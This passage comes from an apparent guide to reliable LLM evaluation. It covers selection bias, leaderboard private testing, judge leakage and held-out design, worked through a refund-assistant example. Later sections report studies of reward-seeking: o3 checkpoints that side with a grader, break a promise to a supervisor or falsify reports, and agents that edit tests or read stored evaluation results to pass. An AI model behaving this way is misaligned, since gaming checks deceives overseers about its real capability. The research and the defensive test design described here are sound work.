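The parts also must not share questions. After their study, Hu and Tang found 12 TREC questions whose exact text appeared, under different identifiers, in both the held-out set and the pool from which they drew the other items. Removing them changed no conclusion, but a team with four wordings of each customer problem could easily have worse overlap, so all four wordings should go into the same part.

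Rerunning the winning version on the selection set takes less work than testing it on new questions, but it only partly corrects the inflated score. New replies remove the effect of lucky replies in the first run, but the score can still be too high because the same questions happen to suit that version.

### Splitting and rotating the items

A team with only 200 questions can get an unbiased score by choosing a version on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen version will tend to be slightly worse, and its score much less precise, than if the team had used all 200 questions for both. In the earlier example with true differences between versions, the winner was 3.1 points better than the average version when chosen on all 200 questions and 2.5 points better when chosen on 100. Its score on the other 100 has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

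The team could then swap the halves and average the two test scores. But a different version may win on each half, so the average measures the team's method of choosing rather than any single version. This distinction is central to *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which separates the question of which candidate looked best on the items used in the search from that of how well the whole procedure, tuning and then deploying, would do on fresh data.

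Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended:

1. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of items that the search never used.
2. It splits the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Scores on the first part set a weight for each candidate, with more weight for higher scores.
4. The weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second part gives one estimate.
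5. The team repeats this over many splits and averages the estimates.

Randomly reweighting the items gives confidence intervals that include the items' effect on both the choice and the final score. The team has to score every shortlisted candidate on the new pool but doesn't have to rerun the search.

The guarantee holds for large samples and a fixed shortlist, and it requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, which rules out always taking the top candidate. The main experiments used very even weights. Under their formula, candidates scoring 0.75 and 0.65 would get weights of 0.525 and 0.475, so the result would be close to their average. A team that will deploy only the winner could choose a setting that gives the top candidate more weight, or use the extra pool as an ordinary confirmation set. SIREN is more useful for comparing tuning methods or budgets, where the goal is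 to evaluate the procedure itself.

#### When the luck comes from the judge

A related problem arises when the shop has its assistant draft several replies and sends the one its judge scores highest. If the judge's scores vary from run to run, the winning score is too high on average. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) addresses this with an estimator that holds out one score at a time. If the judge has scored each draft three times, the estimator picks a winner using the first two scores and records that winner's third score. It repeats this with each of the other two scores held out, then averages the three results.

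This gives an unbiased estimate for a system that chooses with two scores per draft rather than three. Shah and Li prove that no method can give an unbiased estimate for the three-score system from those three scores alone. The shop can get one with an extra call, by picking the winning reply with all its scores, having the judge score it once more and recording only the new score. For four drafts with three scores each, that makes 13 calls instead of 12.

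Unbiased estimates are noisier. For two equally good drafts with ten scores each, Shah and Li's formulas give a mean squared error about 70% higher for the rotating estimate than for reporting the higher average. The biased figure could therefore be preferable for one question, but over 120 such questions the noise mostly averages out while the bias stays, so the rotating estimate is far more accurate. Shah and Li's experiments used only synthetic scores, and their method assumes that repeated scores are independent. The method estimates the judge's average score, so it does not correct for a judge that overrates courteous replies.

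### Limiting what each test reveals

Two methods from 2015, which Hu and Tang cite, allow many tests on one held-out set by restricting what developers learn from each test. The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, compares a version's score on the developers' own data with its score on the held-out data. If the two scores are close, the developers see only the score on their own data. If they differ, the developers see the held-out score with random noise added.

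The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. If the best score is 0.75 and the step is 0.03, an entry that scores 0.77 leaves the published score at 0.75, and one that scores 0.79 raises it to 0.78. Entrants can't build on small lucky gains because they don't see them.

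Real gains smaller than the step also go undetected. On 200 items, a step of one standard error is about 3 points, which is larger than many of the improvements a product team hopes to find. These methods suit large test sets with many entrants better than the refund team's 200 questions.

### When reusing the selection set is safe

Suppose the team has chosen the best of its ten versions, later trains an update of it, and wants to know whether the update is better. The winner's score on the selection set was probably inflated by luck, which reduces the update's measured gain, since that gain is the update's score minus the winner's. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, prove that under certain conditions the team can reuse the selection set for this test without raising the risk of approving a worthless update.

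Reusing the same items saves money because the winner's answers to them are already stored. With 256 stored answers, 256 new evaluations give 256 paired comparisons. On fresh items, the team would have to run both versions, so 256 evaluations would give only 128 comparisons.

The test counts repairs, which are items that only the update gets right, and regressions, which are items that only the old winner gets right. With b repairs and c regressions, it calculates the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The update passes if this probability is 0.05 or less. Both of the earlier paired examples have a net gain of 8 items, but the update passes with 10 repairs and 2 regressions (probability 0.019) and fails with 16 repairs and 8 regressions (probability 0.076).

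The proof limits the chance of approving an update that is no better than the winner to 5%, however strongly the candidates' errors are correlated. It assumes that:

- The items are independent draws from the same population as the questions the system will face.
- Every verdict is simply right or wrong.
- The team chose the winner by its score on the selection set, with a fixed rule for ties.
- The team fixed the update's training data, method and random seeds for every candidate before it saw the selection results. It has to train only the winner's update.

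The last condition excludes a lot of ordinary work. A team fits an update to the selection set if it reads the winner's mistakes there and writes a prompt to fix them, or if it tries several updates and keeps the one that scores best there. Chen and Li give an example in which choosing an update on the selection set breaks the guarantee. Hu and Tang's loops broke the condition in every round because they picked the best of four candidates on the items they were reusing.

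The protection can also block good updates. In Chen and Li's experiments, the winner's luck lowered the measured gain by 1.07 to 1.75 points. In two studies planned in advance, which mixed helpful and harmful updates, their method was more accurate than always updating (by 1.9 and 16.8 points) and never updating (by 4.5 and 5.4). The experiments did not show that it chooses better than a well-designed test on fresh items with the same budget. Its clearest advantage was being able to stop early more often. An item that the old winner got right can never become a repair, so a bad update soon reaches a point where no remaining results could get it accepted.

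The test answers only whether the update is better. The team still needs fresh items to report how accurate either version is.

### Private testing on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena uses a statistical model to turn people's votes between anonymous answers into ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes that aren't ties. If a company tests many variants in private and publishes only the best one, the published rating tends to be too high, because choosing the top score favors variants that got lucky (the winner's curse).

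In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies were doing this. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

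How much the practice raises a rating is in dispute. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The researchers also ran a real test by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

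Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. That is correct, but ordinary noise produces the winner's curse. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes a better objection. The simulation drew ratings from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen, and it combined the gain from picking a truly better variant with the gain from luck. Only the gain from luck is an error, since helping developers pick better variants is part of a benchmark's job. Arena puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

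A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 50 equally good variants each received 3,000 votes, each rating would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest rating would be too high by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. With 1,000 votes each, the average excess would be about 25 points. The 100-point figure is therefore far too high to be due to luck alone. But 11 points can still matter when four models are within 17 points of each other. Even when the chosen variant is truly better, companies that can test many variants have an advantage, and the variant that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other uses.

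Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap how many variants a company can test at once, for example at three. Arena instead relies on new votes. Votes cast after a model's release played no part in choosing it, so they have no selection bias. If Arena pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 from testing would reduce an 11-point excess to between 6 and 7 points, and further votes would reduce it more.

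LMArena introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The tag marks models that were tested anonymously before release, until they have enough new votes. Arena had originally promised to require 2,000 new votes if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, apply the tag to any model tested this way but don't specify how many votes are enough.

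Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants before release, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, the company can't stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard.

Arena also now earns money from the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service for model developers and other businesses reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. This gives Arena a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive, though it is not evidence that the ratings are biased. If the refund team uses the leaderboard to pick a base model, the team should disregard small leads, especially those tagged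 preliminary, and compare the top few models on its own questions.

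## When scoring information reaches the system being scored

Leakage occurs when the assistant or its developers can use evaluation information that won't exist when a customer writes in. It makes the score too high, and adding questions doesn't reduce this error the way it reduces the luck in a winning score.

### Picking answers with the labels in hand

Suppose the refund assistant drafts five replies to each customer and another component picks one to send. During a test, the team has trusted labels, so it can calculate what the assistant would score if the component picked a good draft whenever there was one. That score is an upper limit, because the component won't have the labels when it picks replies for real customers.

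In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) measured how close usable methods come to this limit. The "oracle" is a selector that knows which answers are correct. Hu had a Qwen model write five programs for each of about 960 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and repeated this with three random seeds. The table shows the results for each way of picking one of the five.

| How the program is picked | Solved | Failures repaired | Successes lost |
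|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 72.3% | – | – |
| A different model chooses | 74.3% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests that a model wrote | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| A model from the same family chooses | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
| The problem's public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
| Labels known | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

The best method that did not use a problem's own tests captured only 30% of the possible gain. Using the public tests captured 69%, but Hu describes them as a partial answer key rather than a fully deployable method. The public tests may overlap with the tests that set the final score, and Hu checked only 50 problems for overlap.

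When there is little to gain, a selector can make results worse. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, all five answers were the same 87.5% of the time, and perfect selection would have added only 3 points. The selector from the same model family corrected 5 answers and replaced 15 correct ones with wrong ones. Hu recommends first labelling a small development set to measure how much a perfect selector could gain and how often the real one does harm.

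The same gap appears when software picks a model for each question. Hu compared learned pickers with a perfect one, measuring gains from a default model rather than from the best fixed choice. The better of two learned pickers captured 29% of the possible gain on programming, 59% on GPQA and 91% on maths. The perfect picker's score, which depends on the labels, is therefore a poor guide to what a deployable picker will achieve on a particular task.

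Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, studied software that decides whether a model should answer directly or reason step by step, based on how uncertain the model is over its first 64 tokens. In the fullest version, the model also writes a short direct answer, and the evaluation uses the correct answer to decide which of the two to keep. This last step added 1.7 to 4.9 points on four models. A replacement that could be used in deployment relies on the model's confidence in the direct answer instead. It recovered only 3.1% to 15.1% of that gain on three models and reduced accuracy on the fourth.

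Xia and colleagues state which results use the correct answers, and their main finding, that the software saves computation at similar accuracy, does not depend on them. But a reader who looks only at the highest scores could easily miss the difference. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a trained version of the software was 2.9 points more accurate than always reasoning when it used the correct answers to choose between its own, and within 0.7 points of always reasoning when it did not.

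To avoid this error, a selector may use only information that exists when it decides. This is an old concern in finance, where a trading strategy can look profitable because its code used a price that nobody knew at the time of the trade. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, address this problem with software that gives an AI agent only the information permitted at each stage of developing a strategy.

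For the kettle question, the refund team's selector may read the purchase date in the shop's records and calculate the deadline, but it must not read the stored reference answer or a reviewer's label. The team can still use labels from other questions to tune the selector, as long as it fixes the settings before the final test.

### When the judge is related to the training data

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, then use the larger model to judge the small one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a judge can overrate the small model, because the small model has learned the style that the judge prefers.

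They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the copies against one another. For each student, they calculated

(win rate from its teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

and averaged the result over the two students in a pair. A leakage score of 23.6% would result if each teacher gave its own student 61.8% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38.2%.

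| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

Every row in the table comes from one small model, Mistral 7B, and one pair of developers, OpenAI and Google. In the main experiment, all the large scores involved Gemini, while those for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Leakage can be large, but these results don't show that it is large for most pairs of models. The judges in the last row were also weaker, which may explain part of the drop.

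The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a judge about conflicts of interest would not help. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Showing a model four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, without any training, produced no leakage (−2.7%). If the refund team only puts a few model-written examples in its prompt, its risk of leakage is probably lower than that of a team that trains on thousands.

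### Models that learn to please a grader

The connection is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both produce the same behaviour and scores.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They then gave copies of each version opposite beliefs:

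1. They trained one copy on invented articles, memos and other documents describing a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them more often, the model sides with the grader over users. The researchers repeated this test with other coding habits, and with the developer's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of users. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

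In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish the work.

| Belief about the grader | Early version broke the promise | Late version broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version's 9% depended on what the model expected the grader to reward, though it would look like good behaviour in an evaluation. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

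To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one each to please users, graders and the developer's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The results for o3 come from a single training run, and the upward trend was weaker and mixed on two of the four main sets. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

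### How independent a final judge can be

The usual remedy is to score the finished system with a judge or check that was not used to write training answers, supply rewards, choose between prompts or pick replies. Ideally, the judge should also come from a different model family. This prevents the system from gaining an advantage by matching one judge's preferences, but only to the extent that the new judge's preferences differ.

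In the earlier example, two judges were each wrong on 20% of replies, and an error correlation of 0.39 made both wrong on about 10%. If one is the development judge and the other the final judge, the final judge is wrong on about half of the replies that the development judge got wrong, instead of the 20% expected with independent errors. If the team has tuned its prompt until the assistant exploits the development judge's mistakes, the final judge will probably misjudge many of those replies too.

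A new judge also does not solve the problem that Højmark and colleagues measured, because a model that tries to satisfy graders in general can try to infer what the new one rewards. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The late version of o3 gave an even number. The refund team should therefore remove scoring instructions and other signs of a test from the assistant's input. It should also have people label a random sample of the final replies, and use code to check outcomes that a persuasive reply cannot change, such as whether the shop's records show the right refund.

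### Systems that read the evaluator's output

A system can use evaluation results while it is still choosing its answer. In Wahi's early test runs, agents could open files with results from earlier evaluations, and runs in which they exploited those files scored 100% on six test suites where clean runs scored 35% to 89%. A system may also be designed to use an evaluator. An agent that repairs software may write several possible fixes and use an evaluator's verdicts, reasons or rankings to pick one. If the same kind of evaluator then sets the final score, the agent has an advantage that may disappear with another evaluator.

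Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditRepairBench*, tested for this in 60 software-repair systems. Changing only the evaluator moved the median system 3.1 places in the ranking and caused seven changes in the top three. The researchers then took the systems involved in those changes and blocked the evaluator's output at the point where each chose its fix, leaving the tasks and the final evaluator unchanged. This reduced the movement in rank by 3.2 to 4.5 places for four systems, but made a difference of only 0.6 to 1.1 places for the other three. Hu and colleagues attribute the changes in those three to causes such as inconsistent judges and overlap between tests.

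The contrast between the two groups is less striking than it looks, because the researchers used the blinding test itself to sort the systems into those groups. They also built a tool to detect these connections and checked it on 80 cases in which they had edited the systems' code. Its AUROC, an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.96 on the cases they held back for testing. It fell to 0.83 on 79 cases found by two separate groups of annotators, which is a fairer test, although the researchers chose both annotator groups.

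The evidence for repairs is even weaker. Blocking the connection that the tool identified reduced rank movement in all six systems tested. Hu and colleagues report reductions of 55% to 74%, but the figures in their table give about 62% to 74%. They tested the alternative repairs on different systems, most on only one, so differences between the systems could explain part of blocking's advantage. Steadier rankings are also not necessarily more accurate.

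One of those alternatives blocked every connection to the evaluator. It reduced rank movement by 44%, but the average pass rate fell by 5.1 points. Whether that drop is a problem depends on what feedback the system will have in actual use. A programmer's assistant can often run the programmer's own tests, so a fair evaluation should let it do so. If the feedback exists only during evaluation, the lower score is the right one to report.

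The refund team can run the same experiment by scoring its assistant with and without the evaluator's feedback, using the same final judge both times. If the score drops without the feedback, and the shop won't have that feedback when customers write in, the team should report the lower score.

### Developers who read the failures

People can also carry information from the test into the system. If a developer reads nine failed replies from the confirmation set and adds a rule for each, the next score partly measures how well the rules fit those nine questions, even if the developer copied no answers.

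Automated developers tune systems to benchmark results faster than human developers do. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that repeatedly rewrite an agent's harness, meaning its prompts, tools, memory and control software. They point out that earlier work tuned harnesses using test results from the same benchmarks it used for the final scores. In their experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rewritten harnesses' advantage did not carry over to tasks that had not been used during the rewriting.

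They also compared rewriting the harness with making five attempts at each task. Across three models, five attempts scored 72.3% when the model chose its own best attempt and 82.0% when the benchmark's tests were used to choose it. Rewriting the harness scored 67.4% without test results and 69.7% with them. A team that compares its tuned system with a single untuned attempt could therefore mistake a gain from extra attempts for a gain from the new design.

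#### Frozen splits and blinding

A frozen split fixes which items developers may study before development starts. *HarnessFlow* (2026), another study of automatic harness design, split each benchmark once with a fixed random seed. For SWE-bench Verified, the search used 100 tasks and the final evaluation used 200 others, with the same split for every method. A fixed seed lets other people reproduce the split, but it doesn't stop a team from trying several seeds and keeping the one that gives the best results.

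Controlling who sees the results matters as much as separating the development questions from the final test questions. The people and programs that edit the assistant should see full results only for the development questions. Someone else can run the final test and withhold the replies, the judge's reasons and the list of failures. As leaderboards show, a team that can keep submitting new versions can learn from the overall score alone, so the number of final tests needs a limit too.

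Blinding also helps the people who label replies. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), judge models supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, so the three researchers checked the evaluation judge. They rated 150 responses without knowing which model had written each one, how long it had trained or how the judge had rated the response. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.786 against 0.807). But it rated some kinds of response less harmful than they did, so they used it to track changes rather than absolute levels.

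#### Shortcuts that survive a split

Held-out items do not expose a shortcut that works on the whole benchmark. Suppose every test customer gives an order number in the first message. A prompt that depends on this will do well on both development and confirmation questions, then fail with real customers who leave the number out. *Bad Genius* (2026) proposes keeping the held-out tasks but also changing the test's procedure. If much of the measured gain then disappeared, that would show that the system had adapted to the benchmark. The refund team could move the order number to a later message, change the order of the policy documents or reword the standard greeting, none of which should affect the correct answer.

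#### Protocols and outside panels

A protocol written in advance limits a subtler kind of tuning, in which developers adjust the evaluation after seeing the results. The refund team's protocol should specify the versions, judges, prompts, number of runs, items to exclude and the result that would justify a release. For example, in a study of answer selection, Hu had predicted that tests written by a model would beat selection by a language model. The tests beat the selector from another model family but not the one from the same family, and because the prediction was on record, Hu reported that it had failed.

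For an important release, the team can have an outside panel of people or judge models grade the final version on questions that the developers have never seen. The developers must not use the panel's verdicts in development. Mao and colleagues apply this rule to trading strategies. Their software can compare variants on one period of market data, but it tests the chosen strategy only once on a separate final period and does not feed the result back into the search.

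If the panel rejects a version, the team will want to know why. The panel can describe the problem in general terms, but the next version then needs new questions. Telling the team only "pass" or "fail" is not enough protection if the team can keep submitting versions. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent submissions will pass is about 40%.

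### Cases that no honest system can pass

A team can test directly for leakage by adding items that are scored so that a correct answer fails. Any pass on these items shows that the system did something other than solve the task legitimately.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes tasks from two programming benchmarks impossible by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. Models were instructed to follow the task and leave the tests alone. GPT-5 still passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks in large software projects, but only 2.9% of the corresponding short problems. Models passed by altering the tests or by writing code that satisfied them without following the task.

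These are 2025 models, so the rates say little about current ones. The effects of the test's design are more useful:

- On a set of short problems, clearer instructions to stop and report faulty tests reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.
- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only preserved performance on ordinary tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but it did not stop other shortcuts.
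- Letting a model abandon a task and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% on the larger projects, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Planted items can also be faulty. For the larger software tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran each changed test on the original correct solution and on an empty one, and discarded the item if either passed. They did not check the short problems this way because those had no standard solutions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the larger tasks, still removed 54 of 348 in one group and 66 of 348 in another because the changed test files were broken. A test file that cannot run may fail honest and dishonest answers alike, which would make cheating look rarer than it is.

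*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts that a system can choose to ignore. This is closer to ordinary work, but an evaluator has to decide whether the system used the shortcut. Two judge models agreed on 93.6% of runs. People gave the same verdict as the judges on only 18 of 23 deliberately difficult cases where the judges agreed. Impossible items avoid this problem because a pass is itself evidence that the system used a shortcut.

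The refund team can plant questions with wrong reference answers instead of writing impossible software tests. It could store 9 April as the reference for one kettle question, although the policy gives 2 April. An assistant that works from the policy will answer 2 April and fail the check. If it answers 9 April, the stored reference has probably reached it, or a developer has changed the assistant to pass the check without consulting the policy. The team has to keep these questions out of the reported score and tell nobody who works on the assistant which they are. It also needs more than a few of them, because if leakage affects one question in ten, it takes 29 planted questions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one case.
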